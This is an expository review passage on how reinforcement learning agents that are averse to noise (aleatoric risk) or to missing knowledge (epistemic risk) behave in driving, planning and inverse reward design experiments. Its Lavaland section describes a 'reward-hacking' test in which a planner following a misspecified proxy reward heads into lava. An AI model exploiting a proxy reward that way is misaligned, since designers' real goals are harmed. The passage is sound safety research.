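In the first task, the noise is strongest in the middle of the range, where the learner already has plenty of data, and the gaps in the data lie to either side, so total uncertainty does not show which regions are informative. The canoe task separates the two uncertainties less obviously. A canoeist earns more reward close to a waterfall but restarts at the origin after going over it. Epistemic uncertainty was highest in a corner by the waterfall, even though another corner had the fewest records, because the abrupt restarts take more data to learn.

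The difference is almost zero on the two-branched task (−2.04 against −2.06). In this task, the output follows one of two curves with equal probability, and the data become sparser towards the right. Epistemic and total uncertainty both rise in that direction, so the two rankings favour similar inputs. Cautious planners should behave similarly here for the same reason, but this is an inference, because Depeweg and colleagues did not test a policy on this task.

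### Penalising noise while exploring the unknown

An agent that gathers its own data has a reason to treat the two uncertainties in opposite ways, because it can learn from visiting an unfamiliar state but often learns nothing more from revisiting a noisy one. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) introduces UA-DQN, an agent built on this principle. UA-DQN trains a neural network to estimate quantiles of the return from each action, which are the levels below which given fractions of the possible returns fall.

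UA-DQN scores each action by subtracting λ times the aleatoric standard deviation from the expected return, then adding a random amount whose spread grows with the epistemic uncertainty. It takes the action with the highest score. An action the agent knows little about sometimes scores highest by chance, so the agent tries it. This is a form of Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method. UA-DQN therefore has an adjustable aversion to aleatoric uncertainty but no aversion to epistemic uncertainty.

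The test used a grid of two rows and five columns with a cliff. The agent lost a point at each step and gained 10 at the goal. A short route along the ledge had an expected return of 4.8, with a 5% probability that wind would knock the agent off. A longer, safe route always returned 4. The agent learned to take the ledge with λ = 0 and the safe route with λ = 0.5. The expected returns differ by 0.8, so a λ of 0.5 reverses the choice if the standard deviation on the ledge is above 1.6. Clements and colleagues trained each agent 30 times and changed only how it selected actions, so the change in policy can be attributed to aleatoric risk aversion.

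They also tested two ways to measure the noise. Suppose one network predicts return quantiles of 2, 6 and 10 for an action, and a second predicts 4, 6 and 8. One measure averages the variances within the networks, 10.67 and 2.67, which gives 6.67. The other, which UA-DQN uses, is the covariance between the two sets of quantiles, which is 5.33. UA-DQN counts the remaining 1.33 as epistemic because the networks predict different spreads of returns.

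Under the law of total variance, the average of the variances within the networks is the aleatoric part, and the epistemic part in this example is zero because both networks expect a return of 6. Clements and colleagues instead call the variance within a network a biased estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The dispute is about a definition, but the choice affected behaviour during training. Both agents with λ = 0.5 learned the safe route, but the one that used the variance within a network took longer to find it and fell more often while learning.

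The paper also compared UA-DQN with other methods on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, and UA-DQN did better. Those runs used λ = 0, so they are evidence about exploration, not caution. A later algorithm in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) keeps the noise penalty as an optional term with its own weight. Its best scores were higher than UA-DQN's in four of the five games, but that result compares two algorithms rather than two settings of the penalty.

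*Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023), which appeared earlier in conference proceedings as *Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization*, presents a planner called RAZER. RAZER uses an ensemble of neural networks to predict the results of many candidate action sequences. It penalizes the noise that the networks predict (aleatoric uncertainty) and rewards disagreement among them (epistemic uncertainty). The paper compares RAZER with PETS, an earlier planner that uses the same kind of ensemble but considers only average predicted performance.

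In the BridgeMaze task, an agent had to cross lava by one of three bridges. The upper bridge was the longest and had walls. The lower bridge was shorter but had no walls. The middle bridge was the shortest, but random gusts of wind could blow the agent off it. When PETS gathered its own data, it found the lower bridge and stopped exploring. RAZER visited more of the maze as the weight on its epistemic bonus increased.

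Vlastelica and colleagues then gave both planners the same model, trained on data from a run with the bonus, and changed only the noise penalty. PETS sometimes tried the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58% of runs. As the penalty increased, RAZER's success rate rose as high as 96%. With a very large penalty, the agent became so cautious that it moved slowly and did worse.

The paper's cleanest test of noise aversion used a simulated robot arm that had to move a box across a table. On one part of the route, random disturbances to the gripper made it likely to drop the box. With the noise penalty, the planner slid the box along the table and lifted it only where the gripper was steady. It dropped the box less than 20% of the time even with considerable noise. In this task, the researchers replaced the learned ensemble with copies of the true simulator, so the planner had no missing knowledge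 and the change from carrying to sliding must come from aleatoric aversion.

The noise penalty also helped HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose actions became noisy above a certain speed. PETS largely ignored the noise, sped up, became unstable and ended up slower than RAZER. The planners learned their models from scratch in this task, so the result shows that the penalty can work while those models are still incomplete.

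RAZER also has a separate safety rule, which penalises any plan whose predicted chance of entering a forbidden region exceeds a set limit. The rule does not distinguish noise from ignorance, so it is closer to pooled aversion. A four-legged robot that had to lean over a fragile object almost always avoided the object under this rule, but not under PETS. The rule also made the robot follow its target slightly less accurately. This task also used the true simulator, so the rule again controlled only the risk from noise.

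Vlastelica and colleagues did not test a planner that penalised disagreement in the ensemble, so their experiments cannot establish whether epistemic aversion would have led the agent to a different bridge. Such a penalty might have prevented the agent from gathering the data that made its noise estimates reliable, since their PETS runs show that an agent can settle on the first route that works. They also argue that an exploration bonus must exclude noise, or the agent would keep returning to the windy bridge. Their exploration results support using an epistemic bonus, but the experiments compare different weights on that bonus and do not test one that also includes noise.

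### Comparisons that leave out one kind of aversion

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested only epistemic aversion. It made almost no difference in the grid world. They also used a task in which an investor decides when to take an option whose value rises or falls at random. The agents differed in a parameter β, with more negative values meaning more aversion to model uncertainty. The agents with β at −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like a risk-neutral one. The agent with β at −0.001, the least averse of the three, was overly cautious, as was an agent that used epistemic CVaR.

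Stronger aversion should not make an agent less cautious, so differences between training runs may explain part of this pattern. The reference agent had also trained on millions of episodes, while the others had trained on hundreds of thousands. The results are therefore weak evidence that epistemic aversion changed the policy, and they include no comparison with aleatoric aversion.

In *SENTINEL*, Eriksson and colleagues tested risk-averse agents on a simulated five-lane highway with ten other vehicles. Their agent used an ensemble of four networks, each predicting the full distribution of returns. The risk-neutral version averaged 617 crashes in a training run, and the "additive" version, which is averse only to aleatoric risk, averaged 646. The standard errors were about 100 and 128, so these two results are indistinguishable. The composite version, which adds a second CVaR across the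 networks, averaged 341 crashes, with a standard error of 44.

The composite agent differs from the additive one in having a second layer of CVaR, so the drop from 646 to 341 measures the effect of adding epistemic aversion to aleatoric aversion. The second layer also raised the average of the worst quarter of returns from 21.5 to 24.2, although the researchers use that figure to measure aleatoric risk. Aversion to disagreement between networks improved the worst returns more than aversion to noise did.

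The experiment did not include an agent with only the second layer, which might have performed as well as the composite one. It also does not show that noise aversion is useless on the highway. In another learner, VDQN, adding an aleatoric CVaR coincided with a fall in crashes from 1,252 to 871. The researchers treat crashes as a proxy for epistemic risk, but a crash can also come from bad luck with other drivers.

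### Labels and components in bus control

*Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) reports a result that at first seems to be the opposite of *SENTINEL*'s. It cites the work of Depeweg and of Clements as motivation for treating noise and model uncertainty separately. The task is to decide how long each bus should wait at a stop. A late bus finds more passengers waiting, takes longer to load them and falls further behind, while the bus behind it catches up. The simulator has a line with 22 stops, random passenger arrivals and random travel speeds, and it rewards even gaps between buses.

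The agent estimates the return from each action with an ensemble of networks, called critics, and has one component for each supposed source of uncertainty. The epistemic component scores an action by the mean of the critics' estimates minus two standard deviations, and a further small term discourages disagreement between critics during training. The component labelled aleatoric depends on the size of the networks' weights. Its original justification was that a network with large weights can react strongly to small changes in the next state, which would make it sensitive to noise.

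Zhang and colleagues compared the combined method with versions that kept only one component and with a control based on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. The table gives total rewards in thousands, and values closer to zero are better. The training figures come from three independent runs and the evaluation figures from two.

| Agent | Reward late in training | Reward in evaluation |
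|---|---|---|
| Combined, 10 critics | −435 ± 16 | −446 ± 2 |
| Combined, 20 critics | −434 ± 42 | −441 ± 26 |
| SAC control | −504 ± 30 | −482 ± 28 |
| "Aleatoric-Only" | −519 ± 19 | −554 ± 34 |
| "Epistemic-Only" | −926 ± 170 | −863 ± 130 |

The epistemic-only agent did about as badly as never holding a bus, which scored −841 in a single test run. One of the agent's three training runs collapsed far below the others. A simple rule that evens out the gaps between buses scored −437 in a single run, about the same as the best learned policies.

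The critics may have disagreed because the traffic was noisy, in which case the penalty on disagreement punished the agent for noise it could not avoid. Zhang and colleagues consider the collapse consistent with a mismatch between this penalty and a highly random task, but they do not treat it as proof that the disagreement measured noise.

The agents' labels are misleading. In the bus experiments, the aleatoric component was a bonus, not a penalty. It raised the estimated value of continuing from the next state by an amount that depended on the networks' weights, not on how noisy the current state was. Such a bonus can still change an agent's choices, because it favours actions that lead to longer runs. The aleatoric-only agent therefore had no aleatoric aversion in the sense used here, and the task did not test for it.

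The two reduced versions also lacked the combined version's term for keeping the policy close to actions in its past data. A more tightly controlled test changed only the bonus. The method did better without the bonus in all three runs, by an average of about 262,000, which is the reverse of what the table suggests. This test used a corrected training procedure and kept the term for staying close to past actions, so either difference may have contributed to the reversal.

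Another controlled test changed how the estimates of ten critics were combined into training targets. Using their average instead of their minimum raised the reward by about 24,000 late in training and 33,000 in fresh evaluations. The mean error in the critics' estimates of the real returns was about 673 too low with the minimum and about 16 too high with the average. Taking the minimum resembles an extreme form of epistemic aversion if the critics' estimates differ because data is limited. In this task it mainly made the estimates too low, whatever the source of the disagreement.

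A version for simulated robots did subtract the weight-based term, making it a penalty. With noise added during training, this version scored lower on all four robots than the version without the term. Its penalty on disagreement was switched on at the same time, so the test does not show which component lowered the scores. Zhang and colleagues write that their central result "does not establish a statistical aleatoric/epistemic decomposition". The gap between −519,000 and −926,000 is therefore a difference between two sets of training components, and cannot be used to rank aleatoric aversion above epistemic aversion.

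## Simulated driving and navigation: known noise against unfamiliar hazards

A blind crossing is a known hazard to an agent that has driven through it many times, while a car faster than any in the agent's training is an unfamiliar one. Researchers can build either hazard into a simulator and test which kind of caution helps the agent avoid it.

### Two estimates and two thresholds

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, trained agents to drive a simulated 12-metre truck across a road where it had to give way. Every second, the agent chose to stop, keep its speed or go. It gained 10 points for crossing and lost 10 for a collision or near miss. Objects beside the road hid some of the traffic, and the agent could not tell whether an approaching car would go straight on or turn off. The researchers made the cars ignore the truck, so a bad decision was more likely to end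 in a collision.

One component, the quantile network, estimates the noise. It takes a situation, an action and a fraction τ, and outputs the matching quantile of the return. For τ = 0.1, training penalises an estimate that is too high about nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles where one outcome in ten lies below it. Averaging the quantiles over all values of τ gives the expected return, and averaging them over values up to α gives the CVaR. An agent that picks actions by the CVaR during training is therefore averse to aleatoric risk.

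The other component is an ensemble of ten networks, each with its own memory that receives a random half of the experience. Each member's answer is the sum of an adjustable part and the output of a fixed network with random weights, called a random prior. Suppose the right answer in a familiar situation is 6 and the priors of two members output 3 and −5. Training brings their adjustable parts to 3 and 11, so both members answer 6. In a situation unlike the data, training has not corrected for the priors, so the members' answers differ more and the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty rises.

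Ensemble Quantile Networks (EQN) combine the two components in an ensemble of ten quantile networks. EQN rejects a decision if the variance across quantiles exceeds a limit σ_a² or the variance across ensemble members exceeds a limit σ_e². A backup policy then stops the truck before the crossing if there is still room to brake. Otherwise it follows the agent's own choice, because a truck that always braked could stop in the intersection.

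These limits take effect only when they are exceeded, whereas the penalties in earlier examples lower an action's score gradually. An agent with only the σ_a limit is averse to noise, and one with only the σ_e limit is averse to missing knowledge. Using both limits differs from pooled aversion, because a decision just under each limit passes however large the total is.

### Caution at the blind crossing

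In sparse traffic, the risk-neutral quantile agent drove through at full speed whenever it saw no car. It collided in 10.8% of test runs and took 15.8 seconds on average. An agent trained with CVaR at α = 0.5 slowed down as it passed the hidden area so it could still stop if a car appeared. It collided in 0.1% of runs and took 24.0 seconds on average. Hoel and colleagues trained each agent five times and tested every copy on the same 1,000 runs. The standard deviations of the collision rates were at most 0.2 percentage points.

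Both agents' quantile estimates included a small chance of a collision, but the CVaR agent slowed down because it gave more weight to the worst outcomes. A standard network that estimates only expected returns did almost exactly as badly as the risk-neutral quantile agent (10.7% and 15.9 seconds), so estimating the noise made little difference unless the agent used the estimate to choose its actions.

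The risk-neutral policy was consistent with its objective, because rewards lose 5% of their value each second. A crossing after 15.8 seconds is worth about 4.4 points at the start of the run, and one after 24.0 seconds is worth only about 2.9.

Dense traffic allowed a finer comparison of the two ways to avoid noise, and of noise aversion with and without an epistemic limit.

| Agent in dense traffic | Collisions | Crossing time |
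|---|---|---|
| Quantile network, no aversion | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| CVaR training, α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| CVaR training, α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| Quantile network, σ_a = 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| EQN, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN, σ_a = 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN, σ_a = 1.5 and σ_e = 1 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| EQN, σ_a = 1 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

In one run, a car from the west had slowed down behind another car that was turning off. The agent expected the car from the west to turn as well and rated "go" as the best action, but the return from going had a variance of 12. The truck would stop with σ_a = 3, which allows a variance of up to 9, but go with σ_a = 4, which allows up to 16.

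Adding the epistemic limit to EQN cut the collision rate from 0.3% of runs to zero and added 1.7 seconds. Tightening the noise limit from 1.5 to 1 also eliminated collisions, but added about 24 seconds. Hoel and colleagues take this as a sign that some dangerous situations are rare even in the training traffic, so the agent never learns them well. The difference is small, about three collisions per thousand runs, and the table doesn't include an EQN agent with only the epistemic limit.

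The noise limit can be changed after training, but a CVaR agent must be trained with the α it will use. Hoel and colleagues criticise an earlier driving study in which researchers trained a risk-neutral quantile network and lowered α afterwards. The quantiles then still describe the noise in returns under the risk-neutral policy, which the agent no longer follows. In a small counterexample, an agent trained with CVaR always earns 1. An agent switched to CVaR after training avoids the path to that reward because of a later gamble that it would have declined, so it always earns 0.

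### Cars faster than any in training

In a separate test, Hoel and colleagues raised the top speed of the cars in steps from 15 metres per second, the maximum in training, to 25. To keep noise out of the result, they started the truck close to the crossing with nothing blocking its view. Without an epistemic limit, collisions rose steeply as the cars got faster. With a strict enough limit, they fell to almost zero, but more runs timed out because the truck stayed at the stop line. EQN and a plain ensemble without quantiles gave similar results. In one run with the plain ensemble and no limit, the truck pulled out in front of a car travelling at 23 metres per second and was hit, whereas with a limit it waited.

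For the fast traffic, Hoel and colleagues report results only for agents with different values of σ_e, and none for aleatoric-averse agents, whether CVaR-trained or given a σ_a limit. The results show that epistemic caution changed the policy compared with no caution, but we can only infer whether noise aversion would have failed. A car 60 metres away arrives in 4 seconds at 15 metres per second and in 2.4 seconds at 25, so a network that has only seen the slower cars might predict a safe crossing with no bad tail. But a CVaR-trained truck might leave longer gaps and avoid some of the fast cars by luck.

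The sparse-traffic test has the opposite gap, since it included no agent with an epistemic limit. After three million training steps, the members of an ensemble would probably all predict that about one fast crossing in ten ends badly, so the limit would seldom apply and the truck would drive on at full speed. This too is an inference. Both main results are changes of policy, but they come from different tests with different agents, and neither test compares the two kinds of caution directly.

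### Later drivers that add the two uncertainties together

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses many of the same parts for a car at a crossing without traffic lights. Five quantile networks with random priors estimate the returns, and the policy maximises their average CVaR at α = 0.25, which makes it averse to aleatoric risk. A safety filter then adjusts the chosen action to keep a minimum distance from other vehicles and the road edge. The filter pools the epistemic and aleatoric variances by adding them, and it increases the required margin as the total rises.

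In ordinary traffic, 4.5% of the car's runs ended in a collision or another violation, compared with 14.6% for a quantile-based learner without the filter. In dense traffic the rates were 7.9% and 21.6%. With a fixed filter instead of the adaptive one, the violation rate in ordinary traffic was about the same (4.6%), but the car froze in 86% of runs instead of 3%. Lowering α generally reduced violations, but a very low α made the car freeze in ordinary traffic.

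None of these tests removes either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty from the total while keeping the other. In a further run, three crashed cars blocked the crossing. The total uncertainty rose sharply, the filter made the car brake, and the car drove slowly around the wreck. Such scenes are rare in the training data, but an oncoming car was also squeezing through the same gap, which makes outcomes vary. The filter would have reacted the same way to a rise in either kind of uncertainty.

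*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines the two uncertainties separately and uses them to decide when a driving agent in training should ask an expert for advice. According to the paper, high epistemic uncertainty marks situations the agent could still learn to handle. This is a reason to ask for help, but it does not show which route a cautious agent would take without that help.

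### The same hazard with more or less data

Löhr and colleagues kept the hazard fixed and changed only how much the agent knew about it. In their driving task, the short road to the goal takes eight steps and crosses three hazard cells. Each cell causes a crash with probability 0.1, so about 27% of drives on this road end in a crash (1 − 0.9³). The agent loses 1 point per step and 8 points for a crash, which ends the drive, and gains 40 points for reaching the goal. It scores 20.4 points on average on the short road. A 26-step detour avoids the hazards and always scores 14.

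The agent plans from a fixed set of records. These cover *k* past entries into each hazard cell, with crashes drawn at the true odds, and 1,000 crash-free entries into every other cell. The researchers varied *k* from 1 to 50, and a larger *k* gives the agent more knowledge of the noise on the short road without changing the noise itself.

For each cell, the best-fitting crash probability is the share of entries that ended in a crash. The set of plausible probabilities described earlier surrounds this value and narrows as *k* rises. With five crashes in fifty entries, for example, the best-fitting value is 0.1 and the set runs from about 0.04 to 0.20.

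Three agents planned from these records. A risk-neutral agent maximised the expected return under the best-fitting values. A CVaR agent maximised the average of the worst tenth of returns under the same values. The third agent also used CVaR, but calculated it under the least favourable probabilities in the set. For every *k*, each agent planned a route from each of 150 generated datasets and drove it 1,000 times.

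The risk-neutral agent crashed in 27% of drives, averaged over *k*. The CVaR agent with best-fitting values drove into the hazard when its records showed no crash, because it then predicted a return of 32 with certainty on the short road. It took the detour when *k* was larger, because crash-free records became rare. The chance that three given cells all have crash-free records is 73% when *k* is 1 and 8% when *k* is 8. Once the agent's estimates are close to the truth, the worst tenth of returns on the short road are all crashes and average about −12, compared with 14 for the detour.

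The agent that used the set never crashed at any *k*. Before any crash has been recorded, the upper end of the set keeps it off the short road, and later the CVaR does. The detour has no real hazards, so the agent avoided crashes through its choice of route, not through skill in driving through danger. Taking the detour lowers its score by an average of 6.4 points per drive.

Löhr and colleagues note that the agent prefers the detour only if the records cover the cells along it well enough. Even after 1,000 clean entries, the set of crash probabilities for an ordinary cell reaches up to 0.0019, so the worst-case probability of a crash over the detour's 25 cells is 4.6%. With only 100 entries per cell, the same formula gives 38%.

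### The fourth driver

Löhr and colleagues describe an agent that is averse only to epistemic risk, which maximises the worst expected return over the set. They did not test it in the driving task, so its route is inferred from the task's numbers.

With only a few entries per hazard cell, high crash probabilities remain plausible, so this agent would take the detour. As *k* grows, the set of plausible probabilities shrinks towards 0.1 and the worst expected return of the short road rises towards 20.4. Eventually the agent would take the short road and crash in about 27% of drives, like the risk-neutral agent.

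| Agent | Averse to | Few entries, no crash on record | Very many entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return, best-fitting values | Neither | Short road | Short road |
| CVaR, best-fitting values | Chance | Short road | Detour |
| Worst average return over the set (inferred) | Missing knowledge | Detour | Short road |
| CVaR, worst case over the set | Both | Detour | Detour |

Fifty entries per cell would not be enough to show this reliably. Given the task's rewards, the agent switches from the detour to the hazard when the upper limit for the three cells falls below about 0.18. Up to *k* = 8, the limit stays above 0.18 even if no crashes are recorded, so the agent would always take the detour. At *k* = 50, its route would depend on how many crashes happened to be recorded. With five in each cell, the limit is 0.20 and the agent takes the detour, but with three, the limit is 0.15 and it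 crosses the hazard. If crashes occurred at exactly the true rate, the agent would need more than 70 entries per cell to switch. Running the missing agent at the tested values of *k* would therefore have given a mixed result, and a clear one would need several hundred entries per cell.

### A detour around known noise

By this reasoning, an agent averse only to missing knowledge should enter a noisy region once it has learned the region's average. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, tested agents in puddle world, a task of this kind. The agent crosses a 12-by-12 grid to reach a goal worth 50 points. Ordinary cells give no reward. A block of cells in the middle gives random rewards that average zero, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to go around it.

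All four agents used an actor-critic method, which trains one component to choose actions and another to estimate their value. One agent was risk-neutral, and three subtracted a penalty for variance that they estimated in different ways:

- The existing method trains an extra component to predict the variance of the return.
- Random scaling measures how far the value estimates have wandered around their running average during training.
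- The bootstrap trains ten extra tables of values, each on a random half of the experience, and measures how much they disagree.

The risk-neutral agent often walked through the block, while all three penalised agents learned to go around it, as shown by maps of the cells they visited in 98 runs for each of ten training seeds. In a simpler learner without a separate policy, random scaling cut the variance of the return from about 3,000 to about 500, while the average return stayed between roughly 35 and 40. In a version with continuous positions, random scaling and the bootstrap reduced the variance by 40 to 50%.

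The block differs from other cells only in its noise, so aleatoric aversion clearly changed the policy of the agent that predicts the variance of the return. The bootstrap agent's behavior is harder to classify. Panda and colleagues describe disagreement among its tables as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but the agent detoured around noise that it had ample opportunity to learn.

One likely explanation is that noise kept the tables' values different. Suppose a cell pays 10 or −10 at random, and each table moves a tenth of the way towards every reward it trains on. Tables that train on different halves of the rewards will keep drifting to different values, however long training lasts. Disagreement may also persist because an agent that avoids the block gathers little new data there. Both explanations are inferences, because Panda and colleagues did not test why the tables disagreed. They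 tuned the strength of each penalty separately, choosing the strength that reduced variance most without lowering the average return by more than 5%. The experiment therefore shows that each penalty can produce a detour, but not that the penalties respond equally to noise.

The team found a larger difference in a simulation of superconducting wire production, where all the noise was aleatoric by design. At a penalty weight of 0.01, random scaling reduced the standard deviation of the return from 6.78 to 2.52, while the bootstrap penalty raised it from 4.48 to 5.55. The bootstrap penalty reduced it to 2.52 only at a weight of 0.1. Panda and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a weak signal when noise dominates.

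The starting values weaken that conclusion. With a weight of zero, neither penalty has any effect, so 6.78 and 4.48 should be measurements of the same risk-neutral agent. The gap between them suggests that results vary a good deal between sets of training runs, and 5.55 falls within that gap. With a weight of 0.1, both penalties gave a standard deviation of 2.52. Panda and colleagues did not test either agent on a hazard missing from its training, where a penalty on disagreement would be most likely to produce different behavior from a penalty on noise.

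## Planning under an uncertain reward: inverse reward design

The driving simulations specified the penalty for a crash, but a robot may encounter something whose value its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target. She expects it to cross dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours quick arrival and penalises grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the function does not penalise, so a robot that maximises this reward may drive straight in.

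The function Alice wrote is a proxy reward, meaning that it may differ from what she wants. Inverse reward design (IRD) treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward. The robot infers which true rewards could have led Alice to write this proxy for the map she had in mind, then plans cautiously wherever those rewards differ.

### Inferring the true reward from the proxy

IRD assumes that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour on the training map, as judged by the true reward. If *w* is a candidate for the true reward, the probability that the designer writes proxy *p* is:

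P(*p* | *w*) = exp(β × *V*(*w*, *p*)) / sum over every possible proxy *q* of exp(β × *V*(*w*, *q*))

*V*(*w*, *p*) is the expected return, measured by *w*, of a robot that follows the proxy *p* on the training map. β describes the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks a proxy at random, and at a high β nearly always picks the best one. Multiplying the probability that the designer picks *p* given *w* by the prior probability of *w*, then rescaling, gives the posterior over true rewards.

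The paper uses linear rewards, which give each feature, such as a type of terrain, a weight. Suppose Alice's proxy leads the robot over ten dirt cells, and the only other proxy she could have written leads it over two dirt cells and four grass cells. Dirt has a weight of −1, and the robot considers −3 and −1 equally likely for grass. If grass has a weight of −3, the two routes are worth −10 and −14, so with β = 0.5 Alice would write her actual proxy with probability 0.88. If grass has a weight of −1, the routes are worth −10 and −6, and the probability is 0.12. The posterior probability that grass has a weight of −3 is therefore 0.88.

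Lava is different because neither route contains any, so a lava weight of −100 or +100 adds zero to the value of both routes. Alice's choice is equally likely under every true lava weight, so the proxy provides no evidence about that weight, even if she explicitly set lava to zero in the proxy. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. More practice on the lava-free map would not change this.

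The sum over proxies is hard to calculate because each term requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested two approximations. One replaces the set of all possible proxies with a random sample of reward functions. The other treats the proxy's behaviour on the training map as β demonstrations by an expert and applies a standard method for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

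### Lavaland

Lavaland is a grid on which the robot moves in four directions. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The baseline is a literal planner that maximises the proxy reward as written. The measure is the share of runs in which the robot touches lava.

In the side-effect condition, the robot can recognise all four terrains, including lava, but the training map gives the designer no reason to choose any particular lava weight. The literal planner uses whatever weight the proxy contains, whereas the IRD planner treats that weight as unknown and goes around the lava.

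In the reward-hacking condition, the robot has two sensors, each with its own indicators for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agree in training, so the true reward is equally likely to be based on either one. On the test map, one sensor classifies lava as grass and the second classifies it as a target. A literal planner may head for the lava if its proxy reward relies on the second sensor, while the IRD planner prefers a target that both sensors classify as a target.

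Both conditions are artificially easy because the robot has features that separate lava from safe ground. In the latent-feature condition, it instead sees only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer has forgotten that lava might exist, and the intended proxy values are 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One version fits a linear reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 example cells. Another uses a classifier to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, then applies the proxy values to the labels.

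The IRD planner touched lava less often than the literal planner in the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions. The pattern was essentially the same with raw observations, even though nothing in the robot's input was labelled as lava. All the methods did much worse with the classifier. It has no lava category, so it had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as a target. The classifier also made it harder for IRD to find the true reward and the uncertainty about it, because the classifier's labels are not a linear function of the observations.

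### Why the caution has to be epistemic

A robot can have the right posterior over reward weights and still drive into the lava if it maximises average return. When the reward is linear in the weights, a route's average return over the posterior equals its return under the average weights. The robot therefore plans as if it were certain of those average weights, and the spread of the posterior has no effect on its route.

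Suppose the target gives a reward of 10 and each dirt cell gives −1. A short route crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour crosses eight dirt cells. The proxy gives lava a weight of 0, while the posterior gives equal probability to weights of −10, −1 and 5, which average −2.

| Planner | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 6 | 2 | Short route |
| Averse to chance, given the proxy | 6 | 2 | Short route |
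| Average over the posterior | 4 | 2 | Short route |
| Worst case over the posterior | −4 | 2 | Detour |

If the robot's moves always succeed, outcomes are deterministic, so the planner averse to chance acts like the literal one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never state that movement is deterministic, but their robot moves in four fixed directions and their planner commits to one trajectory in advance, which suggests that it is. The random features in the latent condition do not change this, because the planner scores routes using the feature values of their cells.

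On slippery ground, this planner would correctly calculate the chance of sliding into lava but still value the lava at the proxy's weight. If that weight did not penalize lava, the planner would have no reason to avoid it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test an aleatoric-averse planner in Lavaland, so the claim that it would act like the literal planner is an inference from the setup. They also report no results for a planner that averages over the posterior. The IRD planner differs from the literal planner in both its posterior and its caution, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In the example, averaging alone would produce the detour if the mean lava weight were below −4.

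### Two ways to plan for the worst case

The IRD planner draws a set of sample weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on from the posterior and prepares for the worst of them. There are two versions of the rule:

Per trajectory: maximise the minimum over *i* of the whole route's return under *w*ᵢ

Per step: maximise the sum over steps of the minimum over *i* of that step's reward under *w*ᵢ

The per-trajectory rule is an extreme form of epistemic aversion. The per-step rule is more conservative, because a different candidate can be the worst at each step. In the earlier example, actions U and W together yield a total reward of 22 under either model, but scoring each step separately gave a total of only 4.

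Before their main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the per-step and per-trajectory rules and found the per-step rule substantially more robust. They suspect this is because the planner has a limited number of samples. The per-trajectory rule guards against every dangerous terrain only if a single sample contains a bad weight for each of them, whereas the per-step rule can take each bad weight from a different sample. If two terrains each independently have a 10% chance of a bad weight in each sample, the chance that both bad weights appear somewhere among 20 samples is 77%, but the chance that one sample contains both is only 18%. If this explanation is right, the per-step rule's advantage comes from approximating the posterior, and a better approximation might reduce that advantage.

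Worst-case planning also depends on where zero lies on each candidate reward's scale. Suppose action A is worth 8 under one candidate reward and 3 under another, while action B is worth 2 and 4. The worst cases are 3 for A and 2 for B, so the planner picks A. Shifting the features so that B is worth zero under both candidates subtracts 2 from both actions under the first candidate and 4 under the second. A is now worth 6 or −1, so its worst case is below B's and the planner switches to B, even though the difference between the actions under each candidate is unchanged. A planner that maximises the average would choose A both times.

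The worst-case planner therefore needs a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- Setting the starting state to zero makes the robot stay where it is, or try to, when the candidate rewards disagree strongly.
- Setting the average features from the training map to zero makes it fall back on routes like those it would have taken in training.
- Subtracting a measure of the total reward available on the map under each candidate favours routes that compare well with the alternatives, whichever candidate is true.

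The training average worked best as the reference point. *Inverse Reward Design* attributes this to the similarity of the two maps, since a robot in Lavaland can usually find a route like those in training. The paper predicts that the right choice will depend on the situation. In a new environment with no familiar route, the training average could make the robot search for one that does not exist.

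### The cost of avoiding everything unfamiliar

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid good things it had not encountered before, such as a giant pot of gold. If the possible weights for an unknown object are −10 and 100, the worst case is −10 as long as that weight appears among the samples, however unlikely it is. Drawing more samples makes −10 more likely to appear, so the planner becomes more risk-averse. The researchers suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

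*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines such questions with cautious planning. An earlier method asked a designer about a single training map. The paper's method, RBAIRD, extends it to several maps at a time, including maps with features the agent has not met before. In each query, the program offers a small set of candidate reward functions, chosen to be as informative as possible. For each map, the designer picks the candidate that leads to the best behaviour there, and the program updates its posterior.

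Liampas also tested the planner missing from the Lavaland results, which maximises the average reward over the posterior. The cautious planners used either the worst reward for each state among 10 or 100 samples, or the average minus 1 or 100 times the variance across samples. All the planners used the same posterior, so they differed only in caution. On a sample 12-by-12 map, two of the cautious planners stayed close to the start, by different routes, and the average-reward planner took another path. This is direct evidence that epistemic risk aversion can change a policy. The experiments did not include an agent averse to aleatoric risk.

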